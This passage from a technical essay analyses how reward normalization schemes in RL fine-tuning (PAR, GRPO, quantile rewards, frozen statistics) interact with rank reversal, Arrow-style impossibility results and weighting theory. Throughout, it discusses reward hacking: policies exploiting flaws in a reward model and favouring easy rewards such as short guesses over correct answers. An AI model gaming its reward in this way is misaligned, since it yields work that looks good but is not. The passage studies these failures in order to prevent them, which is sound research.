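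Clipping also keeps rewards within limits, but it failed completely. Its limits follow the running mean, so they rise with the policy's scores, while PAR's references come from a fixed model. But fixed references can't fully explain the difference, because min-max scaling also had moving limits and did nearly as well as PAR.

Both successful methods probably also benefited from making the rewards smaller, which makes PPO's KL penalty relatively stronger. PAR shrinks every gap between scores at least fourfold. In separate runs, raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also reduced the hacking. A run that only divided the raw score by four would help separate the effect of smaller rewards from that of levelling off. Levelling off may still matter in longer training, since PAR kept its win rate through a second pass over the data, while the win rate with min-max scaling fell.

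The sigmoid levels off rather late. The predicted preferences matched DeepSeek-V3's judgments only up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points. There, the curve still has 64% of its maximum slope, so PAR keeps rewarding gains that the reward model can't measure well.

A model can also still gain from an exploit when the reward is bounded. If training fully optimized the reward minus β times the KL divergence, it would multiply each response's original probability by e^(reward/β), up to a common factor. A reward between 0 and 1 can then change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/β). With β = 0.1, this is about 22,000, so an exploit that starts out a million times rarer than an ordinary response stays at least 45 times rarer. With the β of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used, the factor is e^200, which is too large to be a limit in practice. This fits their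 assessment that PAR mainly gives developers a longer window to stop training and does little to improve the best checkpoint.

PAR made less difference under GRPO. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 on raw scores and ended near 0.62 with PAR. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did slightly better on raw scores (0.84) than with PAR (0.81). Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the fact that GRPO has no critic to destabilize.

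GRPO's division by the standard deviation is another likely reason. If four responses lead the reference by 5, 6, 7 and 8 points, PAR gives them all scores between 0.993 and 0.9997. GRPO then spreads these scores out into advantages of −1.64, +0.05, +0.68 and +0.91. The highest-scoring response gets less credit than the +1.34 it would have earned without PAR, but the update still favours larger leads. A flattened reward does lose influence when another reward varies, but only if developers add the two before normalizing, as with fixed limits.

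### Comparing each response with a fixed distribution

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) compares each response with a reference model's responses to the same prompt. The quantile reward is the share of those reference responses that score no higher. A response that matches or beats 90% of them gets 0.9. If the scores are continuous, the reference model's own quantile rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so every such reward starts with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29, whatever its original units.

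Quantiles, win rates and PAR are all versions of the Borda score, and differ in which opponents they use and how they count a comparison.

| Method | Opponents | Result of a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pref-GRPO | The other responses in the group | A win or a loss |
| Quantile reward | The reference model's responses | A win or a loss |
| PAR, several references | The reference model's responses | A predicted probability of winning |

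The choice of which responses to rank against matters most when the flaw affects the reward's highest scores. A response that outscores everything the reference model writes gets a quantile reward of 1, so exploiting the flaw further earns nothing more. In a group ranking, the response that exploits the flaw most still ranks first, so training keeps rewarding further exploitation even after the whole group has learned the exploit.

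### When the easy reward has no flaw

Fixed opponents also help once the policy has mastered a valid graded reward. In this example, the policy has learned to write answers shorter than any of the reference model's. The rank totals give half a point for a tie. The last column adds the length quantile to a correctness score of 0 or 1.

| Response | Correct | Tokens | Rank total | Correctness + length quantile |
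|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 40 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| B | No | 20 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| C | No | 30 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| D | No | 35 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Ranks favour the shortest wrong answer, even though saving another 20 tokens is worth very little. With quantiles, length no longer matters and only the correct answer gets a positive advantage. In a related result, Wang proved that the prediction reward's contribution to the advantage in the household game vanishes once its spread is small compared with the remaining differences in reward. Ranking would give the small differences in the prediction reward their full influence again.

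The brevity reward may level off too late to help. Until the policy has learned to write short answers, a bounded reward encourages them as strongly as an unbounded one, and PAR's curve is steepest at the start. If the policy has stopped attempting the problems by the time the reward levels off, there may be no correct answers left to learn from.

For yes-or-no rewards, the result depends on how the ranking treats ties. Suppose 5% of responses are correct and 90% are short, both in the group and among the reference model's responses. The table shows how far a pass ranks above a failure, as a share of the comparison set.

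| Treatment of ties | Correctness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| As losses, as in the win-rate formula | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| As half a win | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| As wins, as in the quantile formula | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Counting a tie as half a win always gives both rewards the same lead. The rank sum is then the plain sum on another scale, so Li and colleagues' theorem about easy rewards applies and the easy behaviour wins.

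Counting ties as losses favours whichever success is rarer. This protects correctness in the table, but it also rewards the first few guesses in a group of worked solutions. In the simple model, with large groups and no responses that earn both rewards, the policy settles on a mixture in which it attempts the problem with probability ρ/(1 + ρ²), where ρ is the chance that an attempt succeeds. That probability is 40% when attempts succeed half the time and 19% when they succeed one time in five, so the policy keeps attempting the problem but guesses more often.

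Counting ties as wins makes brevity worth 18 times as much as correctness. The quantile paper's result about equal spreads assumes continuous scores, so it doesn't cover this case. If the reference model never solves a problem, right and wrong answers both get a quantile of 1, so the correctness reward has no effect on the problems where the model most needs to improve.

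## Why can adding one more option reverse a ranking?

Of the five responses compared earlier, D won under min-max scaling, A under z-scores and B under ranks. Suppose the policy writes a sixth response with an accuracy of 0.10 and a readability of 6.0. It is the worst of the six on both rewards, yet adding it changes the min-max winner from D to A. The new response lowers both minimums, so the accuracy range grows from 0.4 to 0.5 and the readability range from 2 to 3. As a result, A's total rises from 1.00 to 1.33, while D's rises only from 1.025 to 1.22.

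Decision analysts call it *rank reversal* when adding or removing an option changes the order of two others. It can also happen with z-scores and ranks. In the table, D scores higher than every added response on both rewards.

| Normalization | Added responses (accuracy, readability) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | (0.10, 6.0) | D 1.025, A 1.00 | A 1.33, D 1.22 |
| Z-score | (0.00, 7.8) | A 1.07, D 0.90 | D 1.38, A 0.98 |
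| Rank | (0.205, 8.8) and (0.15, 8.7) | B 6, D 5 | D 9, B 8 |
| Ceiling-relative, fixed ceilings | Any | A 1.30, D 1.11 | A 1.30, D 1.11 |

With min-max and z-scores, adding a response changes the divisors, and so how much readability counts relative to accuracy. A beats D when the readability divisor is more than about 5.13 times the accuracy divisor. Min-max divides by the range, and the sixth response raises the ratio of the ranges from 5 to 6, so A overtakes D. Z-scores divide by the standard deviation, and the response in the second row lowers the ratio of the standard deviations from 5.5 to 4.3, so D overtakes A.

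With ranks, the order reverses for a different reason. D gains two points from each newcomer because it beats both of them on both rewards, while B gains only one because it is more accurate than they are but less readable. A newcomer that was worst on both rewards would give every other response two points and leave the order unchanged. The earlier voting example reverses in the same way. When X and Y are the only options, X has the higher Borda score because 60% of voters prefer it. Adding Z, which everyone ranks below Y, puts Y first.

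### The copy that changed the winner

Analysts have argued about such reversals since the 1980s, mostly over the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), a method that Thomas Saaty developed for decisions with several criteria. The decision-maker compares the criteria in pairs, rating from 1 to 9 how many times more important one is than the other, and then compares the options in the same way on each criterion. The AHP turns these judgments into weights for the criteria and scores for the options. In its original form, it scales the scores on each criterion to add up to 1, and an option's total is the weighted sum of its scores.

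*On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* (Belton and Gear, 1983) began the dispute. Its example starts with three options and three equally important criteria, then adds an exact copy of the leading option, B. The table gives the scores before scaling, then the totals.

| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Total | Total with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
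| A | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.451 | 0.365 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.470 | 0.289 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.079 | 0.057 |
| Copy of B | 9 | 1 | 9 | – | 0.289 |

Adding the copy moves first place from B to A, even though neither option's original scores have changed. On criterion 1, where B is strong, the scores now add up to 20 instead of 11, so each point counts for little more than half as much as before. On criterion 2, where A is strong, the sum rises only from 11 to 12, so each point keeps most of its weight.

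Harker and Vargas, defenders of the AHP who also published a *Reply to "Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process" by J. S. Dyer* (1990), objected that an exact copy isn't a real alternative. James Dyer answered with a near-copy that scores 8, 1 and 8. The order still reverses, with A at 0.370 and B at 0.301.

Peng, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Discussion for the Belton-Gear Normalization of Analytic Hierarchy Process*, object that nobody could have entered the judgments that Dyer's version of the example requires, because Saaty's scale has no ratio of 9 to 8. If they round the ratio to 1, A and B tie before the copy is added and A leads afterwards, which they don't count as a reversal. But adding the copy still determines which option leads, and the full reversal remains under another rounding they tried.

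The added option doesn't have to be a copy of an existing one to have this effect. *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP* (Schoner, 1991) starts with two options that tie, because A scores 1 and 3 on two equally weighted criteria and B scores 3 and 1. It then adds C, which scores 2 and 1 and so is no better than B on either criterion. Each score is divided by the sum of scores on its criterion, and adding C raises those sums from 4 and 4 to 6 and 5. A now leads B by 0.383 to 0.350.

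Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, concluded that the method's rankings are arbitrary. He criticized the principle that people can set the weights of the criteria without knowing the options' scores. In Belton and Gear's example, the weights stay equal, but the value of a point on each criterion depends on which options are present. Dyer proposed combining the method with multiattribute utility theory, which puts each criterion on its own utility scale before weighting it.

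### Are some reversals legitimate?

Saaty and Vargas (1984) defended the method in *The legitimacy of rank reversal*. They argued that a new option can legitimately change the context of a decision, according to Mazurek and Calvo (2025) in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*. Saaty's favourite illustration, borrowed from two choice theorists, is a woman who is choosing between two hats and leans towards hat A. When the shop assistant finds a second hat identical to A, the woman buys hat B because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same hat.

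Saaty assigns numbers to the story in *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*. Style has a weight of 0.4 and rareness 0.6. Before the copy of A appears, A is three times as stylish as B and equally rare, so A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4. Afterwards, B is six times as rare as A or its copy, so B scores about 0.51 and the other two score about 0.25 each.

The woman's choice is sensible, but it doesn't justify the reversal in Belton and Gear's example. Her judgment of how the two hats compare on rareness changed from equal to a ratio of six to one, while in their example every judgment about A and B stays the same and only the divisors change. Schoner makes the same distinction, accepting a reversal if the new option carries information that changes a comparison or suggests another criterion. A diner may switch from steak to salmon on hearing that the kitchen serves frogs'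 legs, because that is evidence of a skilled chef. He argues that if scarcity matters, it should be a criterion, and the method shouldn't introduce it through a divisor.

In his own counterexample, which doesn't involve scarcity, someone rates tennis above golf for enjoyment and exercise taken together, then discovers hiking and gives it exactly the same ratings as tennis. The AHP may now rank golf first, even though this person prefers both tennis and hiking to golf.

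Saaty's better argument is about people who have no standards to apply. A drug regulator can rate each medicine against guidelines built up over years, but a patient who knows little about drugs can only compare the ones on offer. Developers using a learned reward are often in the patient's position, because the reward has no natural floor or ceiling. The options being compared may then be their only source of a scale, but the resulting ranking can still be wrong.

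Kazibudzki (2022), in *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified*, argues that AHP scores are only estimates of people's priorities, so examples that treat them as exact prove nothing. Errors of judgment may well explain a reversal between two close options, but they can't explain Schoner's example, which assumes perfectly consistent judgments. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* argues that reversals don't invalidate the method, but that users have to identify the kinds of decision it suits.

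Among rewards, diversity is a close counterpart to the hat story. If developers want varied responses, a response should lose value when the group contains a copy of it, and a diversity reward can measure this directly. Correctness doesn't depend on the other responses in this way, so adding gibberish to the group doesn't make a wrong answer better or worse relative to a correct one.

### Dividing by the best option

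Belton and Gear proposed dividing by the highest score on each criterion instead of the sum. In their example, A then scores 2.00 and B scores 2.11, and adding a copy of B changes neither score. Saaty and Vargas replied with a counterexample where the new method also reverses the ranking, because an added option can set a new maximum. Even so, the AHP later gained an *ideal mode* that also divides by the best option's score.

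In *Some Comments on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Holder (1990) found the problem in a real decision by British Airways, which was choosing among three operating systems. Its analysts divided each score by the best one on that criterion to avoid reversals, and DB2 came out slightly ahead of TPF. Holder then removed the third candidate, ACP, which meant rescaling the other two on every criterion where ACP had been the best. After the rescaling, TPF beat DB2 by 0.68 to 0.62.

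Holder also reworked a ranking of 16 Israeli football teams, this time with scores that added up to 1. He had to add three identical invented teams before the teams in third and fourth place swapped, because each added option changes the divisors less when there are already many. Rankings of large sets are therefore more stable, but they can still reverse.

The divisors have to stay fixed to preserve the order completely. Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, describe a version of the ideal mode that keeps the best scores from the first set of options as its divisors. If a later option is better, its score exceeds 1.

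Belton and Gear later proposed adjusting the weights whenever a new option changes a maximum, but the ranking then depends on which options came first. Peng and colleagues give an example. If the analyst gives the criteria equal weights while only A is present, B eventually beats A by 3.19 to 3.00. If B is the first option, A beats B by 4.67 to 3.00. Peng and colleagues count this as another rank reversal, but the arrival of a third option doesn't change the order of A and B in either sequence. Their example shows a different weakness, that the starting point determines the exchange rate, and this weakness reappears when developers freeze reward statistics.

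### Distances from the best and worst points

TOPSIS ranks options by their distance from two imaginary ones. The ideal option combines the best score on every criterion, and the anti-ideal option combines the worst. After scaling and weighting the scores, the method measures the straight-line distance from each option to both points and calculates

closeness = distance to the anti-ideal / (distance to the ideal + distance to the anti-ideal)

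TOPSIS ranks the option with the highest closeness first. Costa, Lima and colleagues (2026), in *TOPSIS-RAD*, review earlier work that traces ranking reversals to two features of the original method. It divides each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores on that criterion, and it takes the best and worst points from the options themselves. Adding any option changes the scaling, and adding one with a score outside the existing range also moves the best or worst point.

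The five responses show the effect if TOPSIS uses min-max scaling with equal weights.

| Limits | Responses | Closeness of A | Closeness of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | Original five | 0.500 | 0.506 |
| Observed | With the sixth (0.10, 6.0) | 0.613 | 0.568 |
| Fixed, 0–1 and 0–10 | Either set | 0.648 | 0.537 |

Replacing the sum with distances hasn't helped, because the trouble lies in the limits. Fixing them does help, as Susmaga and colleagues note.

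Choosing those limits can be hard. Costa and colleagues ask what an analyst should do when a new option falls outside them. Discarding the option could mean losing a good one, while moving the limits makes reversals possible again. Very wide limits make real differences look small, as when a grading scale runs from 0 to 100 but real scores lie between 15 and 40, and 35 is already high.

In TOPSIS-RAD, the decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable level and a desired level for each criterion. The method removes options that fall below the minimum before any scaling. With a minimum readability of 6.5, it would have discarded the sixth response before that response could affect A and D. Scores above the desired level are treated as equal to it, like the bounded rewards in the previous section.

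### What this means for a training group

If GRPO sums the rewards before normalizing, adding a response to the group can't reverse the order of two others. GRPO subtracts the same mean from every total and divides by the same standard deviation, so the response with the higher total always gets the higher advantage. The new response can still turn another response's advantage from positive to negative. The order can also be wrong even though it is stable. In the opening example, the raw sum of correctness and readability put readable wrong answers above correct ones, and it would do so in any group.

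Per-reward normalization can reverse the order. Suppose three of eight responses are correct and five are short, with one yes-or-no reward for each property. Both rewards have a standard deviation of 0.484, so a long correct answer and a short wrong one get the same total under z-scores. A ninth response breaks the tie:

| Ninth response | Long correct answer | Short wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | +0.30 | +0.19 |
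| Correct and short | −0.30 | −0.19 |

If the policy also writes the best possible response, which is short and correct, the short wrong answer ranks above the long correct one. If it instead adds the worst possible response, the long correct answer ranks higher. The two original responses and their rewards are the same in both cases.

A reversal in a single group probably does little harm, because a similar pair may come out in the opposite order in the next group. Changes that keep going in one direction matter more. As training makes short responses common, long ones become rare and get large negative z-scores, so the penalty for each one grows. The exchange rate between brevity and correctness then shifts against correctness, even though the developers never decided to change it.

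Larger groups reduce the random part of this variation, as Holder's football example suggests, but they don't reduce the drift. Computing the standard deviations over the whole batch doesn't reduce the drift either, because the batch comes from the same changing policy.

### Freezing the statistics before training

*Quark Medical Alignment*, from a team at Alibaba working on medical question answering, removes both the random variation and the drift from the scaling step. Before GRPO starts, the team runs the supervised fine-tuned model on a validation set and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each reward. For the rest of training, every score becomes

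scaled reward = clip((r − μ) / σ, −δ, δ)

where δ is a limit such as 5. The paper calls this Reference-Frozen Normalization. It rejects statistics that keep updating because early in training the policy changes quickly, which makes the mean and standard deviation fluctuate and can cause the updates to oscillate.

GRPO later subtracts the group mean, so the frozen μ cancels unless a score reaches the clipping limit, leaving only division by a constant. The method therefore adds the rewards at fixed exchange rates, and with fixed weights the order of two responses depends only on their own scores. It closely resembles the ideal mode that keeps its first set of best scores, except that the starting model takes the place of that first set.

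The drawback is that the starting model determines how much each reward counts for the whole run. Suppose it solves 40% of problems but uses the required format only 2% of the time. The standard deviations are 0.49 for correctness and 0.14 for format. A correct answer then scores 2.04 points more than a wrong one, and a well-formatted answer scores 5.14 points more than a badly formatted one, after clipping. One format success therefore offsets about two and a half correct answers, even after the model has learned the format. Group z-scores would bring that ratio down to about one when half the responses were well formatted, although it would rise again as failures became rare. If the starting model never uses the format, σ is zero and the formula doesn't work.

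Clipping creates another problem for graded rewards. If helpfulness starts with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, every score above 4.5 counts as 4.5, so a policy that improves beyond that point gets no further signal from helpfulness. This is useful if the higher scores come from exploiting a flaw, but it hides real progress if they reflect better answers. Recomputing the statistics halfway through training would restore the signal, but it would also change the exchange rates between rewards, just as moving the limits does in TOPSIS.

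*Quark Medical Alignment* also multiplies each reward, after applying the frozen scale, by a weight that depends on the current batch. The weight rises when the reward is below its target or the model seems likely to fail on it, and falls when the reward correlates with others. These weights bring back the dependence on other responses that freezing the scale removed, so two responses can still swap ranks from one step to the next.

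In a blind review of 100 hard cases, senior physicians found 9 severe errors from this system and 21 from a version that adjusted the weights until every reward contributed equally. Both versions used frozen statistics, so the result supports the weighting scheme and not the freezing. Ichihara and colleagues' translation experiment is better evidence for freezing, because fixed statistics prevented the reward hacking there.

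### Why no rescaling avoids the problem

Kazibudzki mentions a 1994 result by Barzilai and Golany that no normalization method can prevent rank reversal in the AHP. This presumably refers only to normalizations calculated from the options being compared, since normalizing with fixed limits does prevent it. Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result about voting in 1951, that no method of combining rankings from several voters meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that using numerical scores instead of rankings doesn't help if each voter's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit.

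With rewards as the voters and responses as the candidates, Sen's version covers any rule that ranks three or more responses using two or more rewards. The conditions are:

- **Any scores:** the rule produces a complete and consistent ranking whatever scores the responses receive.
- **Agreement:** if every reward scores one response above another, so does the rule.
- **Independence:** the order of two responses depends only on their own scores and not on any third response.
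- **Separate rescaling:** adding a constant to one reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change the ranking, even if the other rewards stay as they are.

Every rule that satisfies all four has a *dictator*, one reward that decides the order of any two options it scores differently. The other rewards can affect the order only when the dictator's scores are tied.

The proof first shows that the rule can't use the size of the gaps between scores. A leads D in accuracy by 0.60 to 0.21. Multiplying accuracy by a suitable number and adding a constant can turn these scores into 0.99 and 0.01, or into 0.51 and 0.50. The separate rescaling condition requires the ranking to stay the same after any such change. The independence condition prevents the rule from using a third response to judge whether the gap is large. The rule can therefore use only the fact that A scores higher than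 D on accuracy, which returns the problem to Arrow's setting.

With two rewards, A scores higher on accuracy and D scores higher on readability. Suppose the rule ranks A above D, and a response X is slightly worse than D on both rewards but still more readable than A. The rule must rank D above X because both rewards do, so it must also rank A above X, even though X is more readable. The rule now follows accuracy on a second pair, and repeating the argument with other responses extends this to every pair, which makes accuracy the dictator. If the rule ranks D above A, readability becomes the dictator in the same way. If A and D tie, D is still above X, so A is too, and the argument for accuracy applies again.

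A rule without a dictator must therefore break one of the other conditions. Few developers would give up agreement or accept a rule that sometimes returns no ranking, so they have three realistic choices.

| What the rule does | Examples | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the comparison set | Group min-max, group z-scores, ranks | Independence |
| Imports a common scale | Raw sums, fixed limits, frozen statistics | Separate rescaling |
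| Puts one reward first | Gating on correctness | No dictator |

The last choice is less extreme than the word "dictator" suggests. Correctness is often a yes-or-no reward, so many responses tie on it and brevity or readability can decide among them. Importing a scale can also mean fixing only the zero instead of both ends. If every reward has a meaningful zero and positive scores, multiplying the rewards gives an order that doesn't depend on their units. The shared zero supplies the information that separate rescaling would have removed.

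The theorem covers only rules that can handle any scores, but training often uses yes-or-no rewards. With those, ranking responses by how many rewards they earn meets the theorem's other conditions without a dictator. Adding a response cannot reverse the order of the others, and no choice of units is needed. Yet this count is the plain sum for which Li and colleagues proved that the easy behaviour wins, so a rule can avoid rank reversal and still reward short guesses over attempts at the problem.

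## What does a weight mean once the scores have been rescaled?

Developers usually state their priorities as weights, such as 0.5 for accuracy and 0.5 for readability. Each weight multiplies a rescaled score, so the value of one original point also depends on what the scaling divided by:

effective weight = stated weight / divisor

The exchange rate between two rewards is the ratio of their effective weights. The earlier comparison of five responses used equal stated weights throughout, but the loss of accuracy that one point of readability could offset varied tenfold with the scaling. The last column gives the weights on accuracy and readability that would set the exchange rate to 0.10 under each scaling.

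| Scaling | Accuracy divisor | Readability divisor | Accuracy worth of one readability point | Weights for a worth of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 and 0.09 |
| Min-max | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.67 and 0.33 |
| Z-score | 0.154 | 0.845 | 0.18 | 0.65 and 0.35 |
| Ceiling-relative | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

A and D tie when a readability point is worth 0.195, a rate between those of min-max and z-scores, so the two methods pick different winners. With the weights in the last column, all four scalings would rank the responses identically. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until the developers name the scaling. (Ranks have no fixed rate at all, because the number of points needed to gain a place depends on how close the other responses are.)

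### Weights that refer to ranges

Decision analysts deal with this by defining a weight as the value of a particular improvement. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) describes the usual procedure, swing weighting. The decision-maker imagines an option that is the worst available on every criterion and chooses which criterion to raise to its best level first. That improvement, or swing, gets a weight of 100, and the decision-maker rates the swings on the other criteria relative to it.

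If a developer judges that raising readability from 7 to 9 is worth half as much as raising accuracy from 0.20 to 0.60, the min-max weights are 0.33 and 0.67, and a readability point is worth 0.10 of accuracy. If readability in the next group runs only from 7 to 8 and accuracy's range stays the same, the full readability increase is worth a quarter of the accuracy increase under the same preferences, so the weights should change to 0.20 and 0.80. Analysts call this the range sensitivity principle. When a reward's range shrinks, its weight relative to the others should shrink in proportion.

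Following the principle perfectly in every group would undo min-max scaling, because the weight would be multiplied by the same range that the scaling divides by. The result would be a sum of raw scores with fixed weights. Fixed weights on group-normalized scores instead make the gap between the best and worst response count equally in every group, however small the gap is.

Monat uses a choice between three cars, priced at $16,100, $16,000 and $15,900, to show what can go wrong. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The most expensive car, an Accord, is the best on everything except price. After min-max scaling, the cheapest car, a Cavalier, wins with 7.0 points to the Accord's 3.0. (The paper prints 0.3 for the Accord, apparently a slip.) At these weights, the Accord's combined advantages are worth only $86, but it costs $200 more than the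 Cavalier.

If the buyer chose the weights with an $8,000 price range in mind, the principle reduces the weight on price to 0.18. The Accord's advantages are then worth more than $900, and it wins easily.

### How far people adjust their weights

People adjust their weights much less than this. In *The effect of attribute ranges on weights in multiattribute utility measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) varied the ranges and elicited weights both by asking directly for ratios of importance and by inferring them with regression. The adjustments were too small with both methods, though regression came closer. Weights based on people's own intuitive ranges were no better.

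Their range sensitivity index measures how much the odds of a weight (the weight divided by the sum of the other weights) change, from 0 for no change to 1 for as much as they should. Monat lists their results as 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34, although the paper's text describes the adjustments as typically half of what theory requires. If two criteria start with equal weights and the range of one shrinks to a quarter of its size, the weight of that criterion should fall from 0.50 to 0.20, but at an index of 0.34 it falls only to 0.43. A point on that criterion then counts three times as much as before, although the person's preferences haven't changed. A training program with fixed weights on min-max scores has an index of zero, so the point would count four times as much.

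Later experiments found that the size of the error depends on how people are asked for their weights. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods. By Monat's account, the index was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weights, and 0.63 to 0.78 when they made explicit trade-offs. Trade-off questions had a different bias, giving more weight to the most important attribute than the other methods did. In 2005, Gedenk and Sattler again found a mean of 0.34, with values from 0.07 to 0.73.

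Even an index of 0.62 isn't always enough. In the car example, it gives price a weight of 0.51, and the Cavalier still wins by 5.07 to 4.94.

One explanation is that people think of importance as a general value that shouldn't change with the options. Monat reports that an early study, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives* (1978), found almost no sensitivity to the range and explained it this way. Beattie and Baron found none in five of six experiments. The exception used arbitrary scales for leadership and interpersonal skills, which participants couldn't relate to anything they knew. Scores from a learned reward are similarly unfamiliar, so developers might also judge what a point is worth by the range they happen to see.

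Monat recommends keeping importance weights and using fixed-limit min-max scaling, with wider "global" limits that the decision-maker sets from experience. In an experiment with 42 people and three similar cars, everyone ranked the second-best car above the third with this method, while 14% reversed them with swing weights and observed limits. Those whose rankings differed between the methods had given price a median swing weight of 0.33, against 0.11 for the rest. Monat designed the choices to expose the weakness of observed limits and also decided which ranking was correct, though a buyer who cares about saving $100 could reasonably disagree.

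People's purchases also depend on price ranges. In *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, Somerville (2022) varied the prices of high- and low-quality versions of products in a laboratory. One theory predicted that a wider price range would draw more attention to price, and another that it would make each dollar seem smaller. The results supported the second theory. Wider ranges led to more purchases, and adding a seemingly irrelevant option raised the amount the average participant would pay by about 17%. Min-max scaling with fixed weights has the same effect, because widening a range reduces the value of each point within it.

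### Equal say for people and moral theories

Treating all rewards equally may seem like a neutral default when developers can't say what a swing in each reward is worth. Economists and philosophers have studied this default for people's preferences and for moral theories, which also lack a common unit.

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, give each person's utility the same range, from 0 for the worst alternative to 1 for the best, and rank the alternatives for society by the sum. They prove that this is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of Arrow's conditions. The main change is to the independence condition, which no longer requires the rule to ignore how strong preferences are. The paper opens with a quotation arguing that any evidence about the strength of a preference must come from comparisons with other alternatives, so independence must be dropped.

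Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule from different assumptions. They measure strength of preference in probabilities. If someone considers an outcome as good as a 70% chance of their best outcome and a 30% chance of their worst, its utility is 0.7. They require individuals and society to follow expected utility theory, and society to respect unanimous preferences and to be indifferent when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and nobody else cares. They acknowledge that the scale treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they aren't, and they defend this as an ethical judgment.

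Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue for equalizing variance instead. They consider someone who is unsure which moral theory is right and chooses the option with the highest average value, weighted by each theory's probability. Their principle of equal say requires equally probable theories to have equal influence on the person's decisions.

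They argue that equal ranges violate this principle when one theory sorts nearly everything into two categories. In their example, Sophie gives 1% credence to a theory that forbids lying absolutely, and 99% to a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She could save her family by lying to a murderer. With equal ranges, the lie is as bad under the first theory as forcing ten billion people into agony is under the second, so she should tell the truth. Equalizing variance shrinks the two-category theory, because its values are all at the extremes, which makes its variance large for its range.

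A yes-or-no reward also takes only two values. Suppose four of eight responses are correct, while a graded helpfulness reward gives one response 0, six responses 0.5 and one response 1. With min-max scaling, the top response's half-point lead in helpfulness counts half as much as being correct. With z-scores it counts just as much, because the standard deviation is 0.25 for helpfulness and 0.5 for correctness. The extra weight helps if the top response is exceptionally helpful, but makes matters worse if the response has found a flaw in the helpfulness reward.

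The two formal arguments don't lead to a single standard either. The first measures a theory's influence by its distance from a theory that values all options equally and so never affects a choice. Straight-line distance leads to equal variances, but other distance measures lead to equal ranges or equal average deviations from the median. The second, based on the idea of voting power, measures what a theory gains from a tiny increase in its probability. Counting only how often the decision changes leads to equal average differences between pairs of options, while weighting each change by how much it matters under the theory leads to equal variances.

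Applied to the five responses, the four standards give four exchange rates:

| What the scaling equalizes | Accuracy worth of one readability point | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.20 | D |
| Variance | 0.18 | A |
| Average difference between pairs | 0.15 | A |
| Average deviation from the median | 0.12 | A |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer variance because it is the only standard that both arguments support, and because the versions of those arguments that lead to it seem most natural to them. They present this conclusion as tentative and concede that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right measure.

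### Rewards have no claim to equal say

People have interests, and any of the moral theories might be correct, so there is a reason not to favour one person or theory in advance. A format checker is only a tool, and its developers may want it to have very little influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the objection that nobody can be unfair to a theory, and that objection is stronger for a program that checks for tags.

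If every reward gets equal influence, the influence of a quality such as format also depends on how many rewards developers use for it. Replacing one format reward with two that always agree doubles format's influence. Splitting a moral theory into two identical ones would leave its total influence unchanged, because the two would share its probability.

The case for giving two rewards equal influence is strongest when there is no fact about how their scales compare. Developers' own preferences often provide such a fact, and a swing question can reveal those preferences at least roughly.

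Some of the mathematical assumptions also fit rewards poorly. Karni and Weymark's proof assumes a fixed, finite set of outcomes with a known best and worst, whereas the extremes in a group of eight responses depend on what the policy wrote. The voting-power argument assumes ignorance about which options the other theories favour, but in training the policy learns to write whatever earns an easy reward. Two rewards with equal influence over the choice among eight responses may therefore have very different influence over the next eight.

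Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also oppose normalizing separately within each decision, which is what group statistics do. Their proof that this leads to cycles carries over directly to three rewards with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3:

| Response | Reward 1 (0.4) | Reward 2 (0.3) | Reward 3 (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In a group of two, normalization makes the gap between the responses' scores the same size on every reward, so the response favoured by the rewards with more total weight wins. B beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B by the same margin, and A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4. No ranking of the three responses fits all these results. A fixed scale gives a consistent order, with totals of 1.1 for C, 1.0 for B and 0.9 for A.

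Their other objection is that some decisions matter more under one theory than under another, and scaling each decision separately hides this, just as group z-scores hide how far apart the responses to a prompt are. They therefore favour a single normalization across all the decisions a person might face. For rewards, scaling to equal variance is a reasonable way to remove arbitrary units, but it gives developers no reason to weight the rewards equally afterwards.

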